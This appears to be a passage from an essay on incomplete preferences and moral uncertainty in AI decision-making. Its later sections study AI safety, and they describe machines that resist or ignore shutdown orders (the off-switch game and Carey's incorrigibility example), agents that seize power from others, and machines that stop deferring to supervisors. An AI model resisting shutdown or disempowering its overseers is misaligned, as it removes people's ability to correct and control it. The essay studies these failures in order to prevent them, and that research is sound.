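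Uncertainty in a system's output is no better as a signal, because a model that gives two actions a 50% probability each may lack information or may rate them as equally good. A chatbot can call a choice hard and list the considerations on each side, but Wang thinks it is then imitating a decision-maker, not weighing objectives of its own. He adds that a chatbot trained to predict which choices people find hard would need data that distinguish incomparability from indifference and uncertainty, and that few people understand the distinction well enough to provide such data.

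He gives three reasons why this matters. A designer may be unable to align a system with several values if no exact set of weights is correct. People may distrust an agent that never finds any choice hard. And records of people's choices can mislead a system about their values. Someone who chose Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon from the start, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after much thought.

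These are real drawbacks, though ordinary software has the same limitation and people still rely on it. Wang accepts this but thinks the problem becomes more serious as AI systems do more general work with less supervision.

He proposes an ensemble, a group of reward models with slightly different weights. The agent applies the unanimity rule for sets of utility functions to these models, and treats a choice as hard when the models rank the options differently. Its judgements then pass the small-improvement test.

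Each model in the ensemble is itself an optimiser, so the proposal shows that the Identification Problem comes from using a single function, not from optimising. Wang distinguishes the proposal from robust optimisation, which also uses a range of weights but usually assumes that one of them is correct, though unknown. He has not tested whether an ensemble is practical, and he expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

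Someone also has to choose the range of weights. If the hospital committee accepted only weightings from 50/20/30 to 51/20/29, Regional would beat Central on all of them and the choice would no longer count as hard. Trained models may also disagree because of errors in their training data, and the system would then classify options as incomparable when it only lacks the information to rank them.

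### A planner with incomplete preferences

Some existing software directly represents preferences that leave some options unranked. In *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2025) built a planner of this kind for games against an opponent. They tested it on a simulated delivery drone that moves around a 25-cell grid while a second drone tries to stop it. Each move has an 80% chance of reaching the intended cell, and otherwise the drone lands in a neighbouring one.

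The delivery drone has three packages. It prefers delivering package 1 to delivering only package 2 or only package 3, and it prefers delivering both 2 and 3 to delivering only one of them. Its instructions do not rank package 1 against packages 2 and 3 together.

The planner works in three steps.

1. It gives rank 0 to every outcome that no other outcome beats. It sets those aside, gives rank 1 to every outcome that nothing left beats, and continues until every outcome has a rank.
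2. It checks whether the drone can be certain of reaching rank 0, whatever the opponent does. If not, it tries rank 0 or 1, then rank 0, 1 or 2, and so on.
3. It returns a strategy for the best rank that the drone can guarantee.

Kulkarni and colleagues used it to find where the delivery drone should start. The drone could guarantee rank 0 from some cells, but if it started in others, the opponent could reach the packages first and prevent any delivery.

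The ranks make planning faster but add comparisons that are not in the preferences. If the possible outcomes are Central+, Central and Regional, Central+ and Regional get rank 0 and Central gets rank 1. When an opponent can always block Central+, the planner aims for Regional instead of Central, although the preferences do not rank those two. The researchers acknowledge that the ranks do not fully capture incomplete preferences.

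In the two puzzles about risk, the same method would choose Hare's left box, because both sweetened holidays get rank 0 and both plain ones get rank 1. It would also let Mira refuse her coin toss, because every trade gets rank 0, as does her present collection. Together these results satisfy Negative Dominance, but only because the method ignores how likely each outcome is. The planner would choose a guaranteed outcome of rank 2 over a 99% chance of rank 0 with a 1% chance of rank 3. That may suit a drone under attack, but few health authorities would want to plan this way.

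### Picking an option and resolving the choice

When several strategies guarantee the same rank, such a planner returns one of them. Wang would call this picking, not resolving. To resolve a hard choice in his sense, an agent must come to prefer one option by deliberating, without learning new facts. Sartre's student might do this by rethinking what matters to him, and he would become a somewhat different person.

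Wang doubts that machines can do the same with current technology, though he does not claim to prove it. A system can toss a coin or switch to a single set of weights, but neither is deliberation. Some systems can modify their reward functions, but only within a learning process that people designed for their own purposes.

He is also unsure that we should want machines with this ability. A system that could change its objectives might adopt harmful ones, and its decisions would be harder to explain. Perhaps people should make some trade-offs between values themselves. The best reason to build such a system would be to handle choices that must be made too quickly for human input and are too serious for a coin toss. Accountability might be another reason, since a random choice partly disconnects the result from the agent that made it, but this matters only if machines can be accountable.

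Ruth Chang instead thinks that hard choices arise when options are on a par, because the values at stake are roughly comparable but cannot be weighed precisely against each other. The reasons the world gives us then don't settle the choice. On her view, we can still commit ourselves to one option, and the commitment creates a new reason to choose it. Someone torn between medicine and music can become a person for whom medicine is the right career. Chang thinks that picking arbitrarily is never a fully acceptable substitute for commitment, and that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for a person.

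Wang objects that tossing a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona seems perfectly acceptable. He thinks that Chang does not explain why machines need to recognise hard choices when nobody asks this of older software, and that waiting for a person is sometimes impractical. He also argues that a definition based on reasons does not suit machines because, in his view, no current system responds to reasons.

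The objection about waiting is convincing for a car in traffic but much less so for a new policy on liver allocation, which a committee can discuss for months. Even for fast decisions, people can make part of the commitment in advance. The health authority could decide that its system will choose the plan with the highest fairness score whenever several plans remain unbeaten. The system would then choose Regional without deliberating, and the authority could defend the rule or change it.

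## What does a probability distribution over rankings add?

A partial order built from several complete rankings treats them all alike. If 99 rankings put Central above Regional and one puts it below, the two plans are just as incomparable as they would be on an even split. Eckersley's second proposal, the uncertain ordering, gives the rankings weights. It is a function that gives, for each pair of outcomes, the probability that the first is better:

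Z(A, B) = P(A is better than B).

The probability that B is better is then 1 − Z(A, B). For simplicity, Eckersley assigns 0.5 to outcomes that appear equally good.

The natural way to read a probability distribution over rankings is as moral uncertainty, where one complete ranking is correct but the evidence leaves us unsure which. The probabilities are then credences, or degrees of belief. Eckersley adds that we may never be able to find out which ranking is correct. He also thought a distribution convenient for a system that learns comparisons from many people. But if 70% of annotators choose Central, it does not follow that Central has a 70% probability of being better, because the annotators may share a bias or want different things.

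A value of 0.5 can mean either that the plans are tied or that we don't know which is better. The small-improvement test distinguishes the two cases. If we were certain that Central and Regional were tied, Central+ would be better than Regional with probability 1. If we are merely unsure which is better, one extra point might raise the probability from 50% to 52%. No value represents the view that the plans are incomparable.

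### The 1/n theorem

Eckersley's second theorem sets a lower bound on the uncertainty that a cycle requires. Suppose n requirements, each comparing one pair of outcomes, order n outcomes in a circle.

1. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the requirements, since no transitive ranking can go round the circle.
2. Take the probability that the correct ranking breaks the first requirement, the probability that it breaks the second, and so on. The sum of these n probabilities is the expected number of broken requirements.
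3. That number is at least 1 on every ranking, so the sum is at least 1.
4. If all n probabilities were below 1/n, their sum would be below 1. So at least one of them is 1/n or more.

We can reach this minimum by cutting the cycle at each of its n steps in turn and giving the n resulting rankings equal weight. For the cycle of four populations, P, Q, R and S, the minimum is 1/4.

| Ranking, best first | Requirement it breaks |
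|---|---|
| S, R, Q, P | Quality |
| P, S, R, Q | Dominance Addition |
| Q, P, S, R | Inequality Aversion |
| R, Q, P, S | Egalitarian Dominance |

The first three rank by total welfare, by average welfare and by higher goods first. The fourth ranks 2,000 people at welfare 2 above 2,000 people at welfare 3, which hardly anyone believes. If we give the fourth ranking zero probability, one of the other three requirements must have at least a 1/3 chance of being false. The theorem treats all the requirements as equally important, and Eckersley suggested that later versions might weight them.

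The minimum shrinks as the cycle gets longer. In a cycle of a thousand steps, every requirement can have a probability of 99.9%, even though they cannot all be right. So an argument whose steps each add one second of pain to a life barely constrains what we should believe about any single step.

A system that asks for help only when it is less than 99% sure could therefore make all thousand changes without asking and end up where it started.

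### When do the probabilities fit together?

The theorem assumes that the probabilities come from a distribution over complete rankings. A model that estimates a probability for each pair separately might assign 100% to all four requirements in the cycle. Eckersley points out that we could not interpret such outputs as probabilities about any well-defined ordering, and that the agent's preferences would not be transitive.

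One test looks at three options at a time:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

This is called the triangle condition, and it holds because any ranking that puts A over B and B over C also puts A over C. If A is better than B with 90% probability, and B is better than C with 90% probability, then both are true with at least 80% probability, so A must be better than C with at least that probability. A model that assigns 70% to A over C is therefore inconsistent, even though all three of its probabilities favor the order A, B, C.

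Conversely, a table can pass the test even though its majorities form a cycle. This happens in the 40/35/25 table from the discussion of Arrow's theorem, where the sum is 65% + 75% − 40%, which is exactly 100%. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* notes that neither property implies the other.

With up to five options, any choice probabilities that pass the triangle test could come from a distribution over rankings. Psychologists use the test to check whether a person whose choices vary between occasions might still have a transitive ranking on each occasion. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied the test to people with damage to part of the frontal lobe, who chose between each pair of five items up to 15 times.

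With more options, the test is no longer sufficient, and the full list of conditions soon becomes unmanageable. Mathematicians treat each table of probabilities as a point in a space with one dimension for each ordered pair of options. Each ranking is also a point, with coordinates that are all 0 or 1. The tables that come from some distribution over rankings fill a shape called the linear ordering polytope, which has the rankings as its corners. Each flat side of the shape corresponds to a condition that a table must meet. Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017) report in *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* that the shape for eight options has 40,320 corners and at least 488,602,996 sides. They knew of no complete list of conditions for more than seven options.

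They avoid this by describing a simpler shape in a space with more dimensions, derived from a network in which each path represents one ranking. If each link adds one option to the ranking, eight options need only 1,024 links. But the number of links more than doubles with each additional option, so this method does not help a system that compares hundreds of outcomes.

A designer can avoid the problem by starting with a short list of complete rankings, giving each a credence, and calculating the table from those. Eckersley thought even this might be inconvenient for a learning system, because its comparisons may be too sparse and unstable to commit it to any ranking. The system would then aim for transitivity without always achieving it, and might have to keep records and "regret" past actions that later learning made look wrong.

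### Different decisions from the same beliefs

A partial order can leave an agent without a ranking of two options, whereas probabilities seem to give it a basis for choosing between them. Suppose the 40/35/25 table describes one agent's credences in three moral theories. The numbers for A, B and C are how good each option is according to each theory, and we assume for now that all three theories use the same scale.

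| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second | 35% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Third | 25% | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Expected value | | 1.65 | 0.55 | 2.675 |

If the agent always switches to whichever option is probably better, the cycle in the table will take it from A to C, from C to B and back to A, which makes it easy to exploit with a money pump.

The agent could instead follow the theory it finds most likely, and pick A. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, explain that this choice can depend on how finely theories are divided. Someone with 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, split evenly among ten versions, has only 9% credence in each version, so this rule makes them act as an egoist. Here, dividing the first theory into two versions at 20% each would make the second theory the most likely and change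 the choice to B, even if both versions rank the options identically. A rule that picks the option most likely to be best avoids this problem and still picks A, but it ignores how much is at stake under each theory.

A Borda count over the theories picks B, for the same reason it did when the percentages were shares of voters. Expected value multiplies each theory's numbers by the agent's credence in that theory and adds them up. It picks C, which the agent's favourite theory ranks last, because the third theory assigns much larger differences in value between the options.

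There are good reasons to take stakes into account. People insure their homes although they will probably never make a claim. But expected value ranks every pair of options, so it is a complete ranking and Arrhenius's theorems apply to it. Suppose an agent gives a 25% credence to each of the four rankings of P, Q, R and S and then orders the populations by expected value. Whatever numbers it uses, that ordering breaks at least one requirement every time the case comes up, not one time in four, so the uncertainty in the agent's beliefs does not carry over to its choices.

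### Comparing what is at stake

The third theory's numbers determined the choice of C, and it is hard to see where such numbers could come from. Greaves and Ord give an example in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (2017). Four people with an average welfare of 50 have a total of 200, and sixteen people with an average of 25 have a total of 400. An agent with equal credence in the total and average views could weigh the gain of 200 in total welfare against the loss of 25 in average welfare and choose the larger population. But multiplying every average by a million would leave the average view's ranking unchanged, and the agent would then choose the smaller population.

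Some philosophers conclude that nobody can compare stakes across theories. Greaves and Ord describe three ways to do it.

- Match the theories where they agree. One theory might count everyone's welfare and another only that of people alive now. Both value a benefit to a living person, so we can give that benefit the same number on each.
- Give every theory an equal say. We might set the gap between its best and worst options to 1, or equalise the variance of its values.
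- Assume that there is a universal scale. The total view is then a family of theories that agree about every ranking but differ in how much is at stake, and the agent needs a credence in each member.

The second method removes the advantage of the third theory in the table. If that theory's values for C, A and B become 1, 0.5 and 0, B has an expected value of 0.55, A has 0.525 and C has 0.425. The Borda count gives the same order, so the agent has lost the information about stakes that was the reason for using expected value.

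Equalising variance has more support than equalising the range. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord devote a chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) to this method, which they call variance voting. But any method of this kind has to specify which options to include. If it includes only those now available, it breaks Arrow's Independence condition, as the 0-to-100 scale for voters did. If it includes every possible option, the range or variance is hard to define.

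### Large populations favour total welfare

Greaves and Ord found that the choice of scale sometimes makes no difference in the end. Suppose an agent has 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view, and treats one point of average welfare as worth a million points of total welfare. Everyone alive has a welfare of 100, and the agent can add one person with a welfare of 50.

On the total view this is a gain of 50 points, whatever the population. On the average view it is a loss that shrinks as the population grows, because one person has less effect on the average. With these numbers the agent should refuse to add the person if the population is below about 99 million, and add them if it is larger. A different credence or exchange rate would move that threshold but not remove it. The usual intuition is the opposite, that extra people of below-average welfare are more welcome when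 the population is small.

Greaves and Ord show that the same thing happens in choices about human extinction and settling other planets. As the number of possible future people grows, the stakes grow without limit on the total view but stay bounded on competing views, including those that count only people who are alive now or who will exist whatever we do. So for any credence in the total view above zero, the option that is best on that view has the highest expected value once the population is large enough.

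By their rough figures, real populations may be large enough. They suppose that humanity would last another million years, with seven billion new people each century, and that the present generation can give up 0.1% of its welfare to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000.

1. A million years is 10,000 more generations, so the lower risk is worth a tenth of one generation's welfare on the total view.
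2. The cost is a thousandth of one generation's welfare, so the benefit is a hundred times the cost.
3. A view that counts only living people includes the cost and ignores almost all of the benefit. If the two views value a living person's welfare equally, the total view prevails when its credence is more than about 1% of the other view's.

In their example of settling 100,000 planets, a credence of about one in 100 million is enough. This is less likely to happen with the methods that give each theory an equal say, though it still can with some of them.

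Strictly, the winning view is a critical-level view, and the total view is the special case where the critical level is zero. Several critical-level views combine into one, whose critical level is the average of theirs, weighted by credence. An agent with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with a critical level of 5 acts as if it had 50% credence in a view with a critical level of 1. For any population of excellent lives, it will prefer some vast population of lives with welfare barely above 1.

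Greaves and Ord accept that this may be a reason to reject expected value in extreme cases. They compare it to Nick Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed mugger promises to use secret powers to give an enormous reward to anyone who hands over a wallet. Even a tiny credence in the promise seems to make handing over the wallet the best choice. But they think the results about extinction and space settlement are more like buying insurance. They argue that nobody who has followed the debate honestly should have less than about 1% credence in total and critical-level views together.

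That defence is reasonable for a person deciding how to act, but it does not answer Eckersley's objection to building disputed conclusions into software. The system would follow the total view in its largest decisions even if its designers thought that view was probably wrong. The analysis also leaves out theories with gaps or cycles in their rankings, so it gives no guidance on how to act when we have some credence in a partial order.

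Rejecting the total view altogether might change less than one would expect. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) shows that when our choices leave a very large number of people unaffected, ranking by average welfare gives the same results as a critical-level view. This is because adding a person with above-average welfare raises the average by an amount nearly proportional to how far their welfare exceeds it. The critical level is therefore roughly the average welfare of the unaffected people.

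### A parliament of theories

Bostrom suggested in 2006 that an agent could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates bargain and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes always wins. The false belief gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with small minorities, and choosing the option with the most votes avoids the risk that a very unpopular option wins by luck.

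Suppose the agent has 60% credence in one theory and 40% in another. Each theory assigns 10 to its own top-ranked option, 0 to the other's, and 5.5 to a compromise. If these scales were comparable, an agent maximising expected value would choose the first theory's top-ranked option, which has an expected value of 6, over the compromise, which has 5.5.

If the delegates in the parliament made no deal, they would expect 6 for the first theory and 4 for the second. They could agree that 20% of them will vote for the first theory's favourite and 80% for the compromise, which would raise those expectations to 6.4 and 4.4. The compromise would then win the actual vote. The delegates can reach this deal without comparing one theory's scale with the other's.

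Newberry and Ord suggest that a parliament could also choose compromises that expected value can never pick, such as the hospital authority's Split plan, but this depends on the parliament's rules. If the delegates care only about expected value, and failing to reach a deal means a lottery between Central and Regional, each side will accept a compromise only if it is at least as good for them as the lottery. A compromise like Split can't meet that condition for both sides, because it falls below the line between Central and Regional.

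The parliament also has trouble with a series of decisions. If three theories each have a probability of one third, its preferences can form a Condorcet cycle. If it then considers each choice separately, it may make a series of decisions that ranks below another available series under every theory. Letting the delegates settle every future decision at once would solve this, but no one could carry out the calculation. Newberry and Ord think this problem is close to unavoidable for any method that prevents a theory from dominating just because it assigns enormous stakes.

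*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) replaces the informal parliament with bargaining theory. The standard bargaining solution, due to John Nash, picks the option that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. Multiplying all of one moral theory's values by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the choice stays the same.

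### Thresholds and random choices

Eckersley proposed simpler rules. Under one of them, the agent takes the action most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by some margin, and otherwise asks a supervisor. With a margin of ten percentage points, the agent in the table would ask, because A is only five points ahead of B. This rule is also sensitive to near-duplicates. If a second version of A splits A's 40% evenly with the original, B takes the lead.

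Another of his rules chooses at random among the actions that are sufficiently likely to be best, giving more weight to likelier ones. With a cut-off of 30%, the agent would pick A about 53% of the time and B about 47%. Eckersley accepted that such rules must sometimes break a requirement, but he thought they would at least not systematically favour some objectives over others. He also thought they resembled how wise and cautious people respond to moral dilemmas.

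The system's behavior depends on how often it draws a ranking. If it gives the four rankings of P, Q, R and S equal weight and draws one for each decision, it respects each requirement three times in four. But if someone offers to swap P for Q, Q for R, R for S and S for P, it has about a 32% chance of accepting all four offers and ending up where it began. This can't happen if it draws one ranking at the start and keeps it, because it then has an ordinary complete ranking. However, it will always break the same requirement.

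Eckersley compared his rules to quantilisers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantiliser starts with a probability distribution over actions that people regard as fairly safe, such as the plans that experienced officials might write. It ranks those plans by expected utility and draws one at random from, say, the top tenth, in proportion to their original probabilities. This makes no plan more than ten times as likely as it was originally. If one in 100,000 of the officials' plans would be a disaster, the chance that the quantiliser picks a disastrous one is at most one in 10,000, even if its utility function wrongly ranks such plans at the top.

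The resemblance is limited because a quantiliser uses a single utility function and gets its guarantee from the trusted distribution. Eckersley's random rule has no such distribution, so if the system is wrongly confident that a harmful action is best, nothing limits how often it takes that action.

### Experiments with learning agents

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) tests two decision rules on simulated agents that learn by trial and error in small grid versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it onto a track where it hits one. The agent divides its credence between a utilitarian theory, which counts all harm, and a deontological theory, which counts only harm the agent causes.

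Their first rule, Nash voting, gives each theory its own learner and an equal budget of votes. The learners cast votes for or against actions, and the system multiplies the votes by each theory's credence and picks the action with the highest total. In the basic problem, the theory with more credence always determined the action, however large X was, because both learners used their whole budget on the result their theory ranked higher. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row, without knowing in advance how many people the second would threaten, the learners saved some votes if the first case was minor.

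The second rule is a form of variance voting. It divides each theory's values by their standard deviation across the available actions, multiplies them by the credence in that theory, and adds the results. This rule removes tactical voting, and under it the agent became more willing to divert the trolley as X grew.

Ecoffet and Lehman then added a compromise. The agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing.

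| Theory | Push the man | Divert towards two | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is neither theory's first choice, but it avoids the worst result for both when X is more than two. Nash voting almost never chose it, except occasionally when the learners had trained without knowing which theory they would face. This suggests that tactical voting was partly responsible. Variance voting chose to divert the trolley whenever the credences were fairly close.

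Variance voting failed a different test. The researchers gave the agent in the basic problem a "doomsday" action, worth −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one. The agent never took this action, but it now often did nothing where it had previously diverted the trolley.

A one-step version shows why. In it, the credences are equal and X is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10. The table gives the weights for and against diverting the trolley when X is 10, before multiplying by credence.

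| | Utilitarian weight for diverting | Deontological weight against |
|---|---|---|
| Without the doomsday action | 9 ÷ 2.7 = 3.4 | 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 |
| With the doomsday action | 9 ÷ 140 = 0.06 | 1 ÷ 4.5 = 0.22 |

The doomsday action increases the spread of the utilitarian values far more than it does the spread of the deontological ones, so the utilitarian preference between the other two actions counts for less. This violates Arrow's independence condition. The designers could fix this case by deleting the doomsday action, which both theories rank last, but Ecoffet and Lehman saw no obvious way to extend that fix to harder cases. Nash voting did not have this problem, but it was often unstable in training. Ecoffet and Lehman also worried that a learner for one theory might create emergencies for the other in order to exhaust its votes.

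Once the spreads have settled, variance voting is equivalent to maximising a single reward function, a weighted sum of the theories' values. An agent that used it to choose between populations would therefore still be subject to Arrhenius's theorems. One practical advantage is that designers can change the agent's credences without retraining it, if they first train it on many different credences.

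These experiments used tiny environments with two theories and hand-written values, and Ecoffet and Lehman called for tests in more realistic settings. Later work has explored other designs, including one based on moral reasons in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025).

Ecoffet and Lehman also suggest that a common scale for the theories may be difficult but not impossible to find. Researchers could ask experts how much is at stake on each theory, or infer it from what people recommend when they are unsure which theory is right. Since choices between two options do not show how strongly people prefer one to the other, researchers would have to ask about that directly, or ask about gambles.

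## Does uncertainty about the objective make an agent safer?

Eckersley hoped that uncertain objectives would also make powerful agents less dangerous. Writers on AI safety worry about instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to have the same reasons for taking power from others. An agent with almost any specific goal can expect some people, companies or governments to work against it, so it may have reason to take away their ability to do so. Eckersley thought this problem was closely connected to moral certainty, and he proposed two conjectures.

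- Totalitarian convergence: powerful agents that are certain of an open-ended objective, one that always rewards having more of something, will try to disable or disempower others in all or almost all cases.
- Pluralistic non-convergence: powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not do this, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

Eckersley did not prove either claim. His main support was an analogy with politics, where totalitarian movements have often claimed moral certainty. The words "almost all" allow for objectives designed in detail to protect every other agent, though he doubted that anyone could define one. He also limited the claim to open-ended objectives. Bostrom had argued that even the goal of making exactly one million paperclips could be dangerous, because the agent could never be sure it had counted correctly. Eckersley thought designers could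 probably prevent this by rounding the agent's probability of success or by attaching a small penalty to further actions.

The most relevant theorems are about a narrower question, which is whether an agent will let a person switch it off.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine that tries to do what is best for a person without knowing exactly what that is. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

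Suppose a hospital's AI system is considering a new rota for surgeons. It gives the rota a 60% chance of being good, worth 10 points, and a 40% chance of being bad, worth −10. The supervisor knows which it is.

| Option | Rota is good (60%) | Rota is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the supervisor blocks the rota only when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the supervisor never errs, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

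The result depends on the machine treating the supervisor's decision as evidence. If a random event such as lightning stopped the machine half the time, waiting would be worth only 1 point and the machine should act. Uncertainty alone has no effect, because an agent that cannot learn more about its objective behaves exactly as if it were maximising the average of the objectives it considers possible.

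### When deference fades or fails

The advantage of waiting shrinks as the machine learns. Once it is 99% sure that the rota is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9, so acting would be better if asking reduced the value of waiting by more than 0.1.

Human error makes this worse. If the supervisor makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e in the original example, which is better than acting as long as e is below 40%. If the machine is 99% confident that the rota is good, waiting is better only if the supervisor is wrong less than 1% of the time. In general, a machine that expects the rota to be good will wait only if the supervisor's error rate is lower than the probability that the rota is bad.

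Sometimes we want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But the machine has to estimate the supervisor's error rate, and may get it wrong. If it estimates 50% when the true rate is 5%, it will value waiting at 1 point instead of 5.5, and will act without waiting.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that deference can also fail because of a mistake in the machine's objective. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework in which a machine learns a person's objective by interacting with them.) In the paper's example, a safe action is worth 1 point. A risky action is worth either 2 points or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that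 makes the machine value the bad case at 54 instead of −50.

A faulty machine is uncertain which case it is in, but it ignores an order to shut down because it infers from the order that it is probably in the bad case, which it values even more than the good one. There is a 5% chance that the machine is faulty and the case is bad, which lowers the person's expected score by 2.5 points. The person can never gain more than 2 points from the game, so its expected value for them is negative whatever orders they give.

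If the programmers instead hard-code the machine to shut down on command, the person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine ignores the recommendation. The game is then worth 0.9 points, because the machine works correctly 90% of the time. This protection fails if the machine can pursue its objective without entering a state where the command works.

Carey considered two remedies. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working machine shut down unnecessarily. A reward exactly equal to what the machine would have expected from continuing works if avoiding the button has a small downside, but fails if avoiding it has a small benefit.

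The theorems about deference assume that the machine's beliefs about the objective are correct, so they do not cover these cases. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that researchers disagreed about whether it is desirable for deference to depend on uncertainty. Carey thought it more realistic to verify one small shutdown module than to get every prior probability right. Designers also cannot solve the problem by adding as much uncertainty as possible, because too much can make a system perform badly, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes.

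### Learning from noisy comparisons

The original game leaves out how the machine learns about the person's utilities. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treated the game more formally but also left this out. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon add this learning in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* by using a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message to another.

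1. The person has a utility function that the machine cannot observe.
2. The person sends a message, which is a set of comparisons between pairs of options. Some of them may be mistaken, especially when the two options have similar utilities.
3. The machine uses the comparisons to estimate the utility function, and chooses a new option to set against the current one.
4. It then adopts the new option, keeps the current one, or lets the person decide.

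The machine's payoff is the person's utility. The machine's best choice depends on whether the person makes mistakes and whether the machine is uncertain about that utility.

| | Machine is certain | Machine is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Person sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the amounts of error and uncertainty |

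Suppose the machine is certain that Regional is worth 58 and Central 57, and that the committee would pick Regional 90% of the time. Deferring is then worth 57.9, so the machine chooses Regional without asking. A neural network that gives each option a single score, as the reward models behind chatbots usually do, counts as certain even if its scores are wrong.

Benavoli and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a utility function at random, generated 30 noisy comparisons from it, and used four methods to estimate the function from those comparisons. One method gave only the most probable function, and an agent using it never deferred. The other three represented uncertainty with varying accuracy. Agents using any of these three sometimes deferred, and their decisions were fairly similar.

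The zero for point estimates follows from the theorem, so it is not independent evidence. It is more useful to know that an approximation of the uncertainty that took little compute led to decisions close to those of the most accurate method. The people were also simulated, and their errors were exactly the kind that the machine's model assumed.

Any penalty for communicating weakens deference further, and a machine that is certain then never defers, even to a person who never errs. A hospital that penalised its system for interrupting doctors would therefore give it a reason not to consult them. Benavoli and colleagues also proved that the person gains nothing by sending dishonest comparisons in the basic game, but they left repeated games for later work.

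All of this assumes the two players have the same beliefs about the world. Garber and colleagues have shown that the guarantees can fail otherwise, and Benavoli and colleagues accept this limitation. A machine that shared a doctor's values but held different beliefs about a drug's side effects could have good reason, given those beliefs, not to let the doctor decide.

### Forced choices look like mistakes

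The comparisons in the message may contain another kind of noise if the machine's designers make a person choose between options that the person finds incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues assume that a person with two utility functions in mind resolves the conflict by taking a weighted average of the two, with a weight that varies somewhat from one choice to the next.

The hospital committee could do this with its two extreme weightings, function 1 (Central 57, Regional 58) and function 2 (Central 62, Regional 56). Central wins 58 to 57.6 if the committee puts 80% of the weight on function 1, but Regional wins 57.8 to 57.5 if it puts 90% there.

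Let d<sub>1</sub> and d<sub>2</sub> be the lead of option X over option Y on the two functions, t the average weight on function 1, and τ the standard deviation of that weight. Benavoli and colleagues proved that, when τ is small,

P(person picks X) ≈ Φ((t·d<sub>1</sub> + (1 − t)·d<sub>2</sub>) / (τ·|d<sub>1</sub> − d<sub>2</sub>|)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the standard formula for a person who has one utility function and makes random errors, except that the size of the errors depends on the pair. With an average weight of 85% and a standard deviation of five percentage points, the committee picks Central over Regional about 56% of the time. It picks Central+ over Central practically every time, because both functions favour Central+ by similar amounts.

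A rational person therefore looks error-prone to the machine, but only on hard choices. If the machine is certain of its estimate, it will never defer to that person. This is a serious problem for high-stakes systems, because a supervisor's judgement matters most in hard choices between important values.

To fix this, Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that two options are incomparable and having the machine learn several utility functions. Deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, whether or not the machine is uncertain. They also expect the machine to defer more often, because several functions are harder to estimate than one.

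This guarantee is weaker than the earlier one, although they describe the two as essentially the same. "Never dominated" means only that the machine may defer, not that it must. Suppose the authority already has Central and the machine proposes Regional. If the machine asks, the committee will keep Central, because the model assumes that people stay with the current option unless the new one is better. But the machine's objective also allows it to adopt Regional without asking, because the result is incomparable with Central. The machine needs a further rule, such as asking whenever it cannot rank its options.

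### Giving shutdown lexical priority

Benavoli and colleagues treat shutdown separately. They want a machine that never blocks a shutdown the person has requested, never causes one the person hasn't requested, and otherwise keeps its preferences between tasks independent of its preferences about shutdown.

With an ordinary utility function, the designer can meet these requirements by adding a bonus for obeying the instruction that is larger than anything the machine could gain from its tasks. If the bonus is 100 points and disobeying would let the machine complete tasks worth 30 points each, it obeys when three tasks are at stake but disobeys when there are four, which are worth 120 points. No finite bonus is enough for every possible number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make the machine useless, because every way of obeying would have infinite value and the utility function would rank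 good and bad ones equally.

Lexical priority solves this. The machine first compares options by whether they obey the shutdown instruction, and considers the tasks only to break ties. This ordering violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern Continuity axiom, which is what "non-Archimedean" in the title refers to.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend building this priority in, because a machine may not learn it from data. If the comparisons do not record whether the person had asked for a shutdown, the machine learns only which outcome people preferred more often. It may then always prefer to shut down, or always prefer to keep running.

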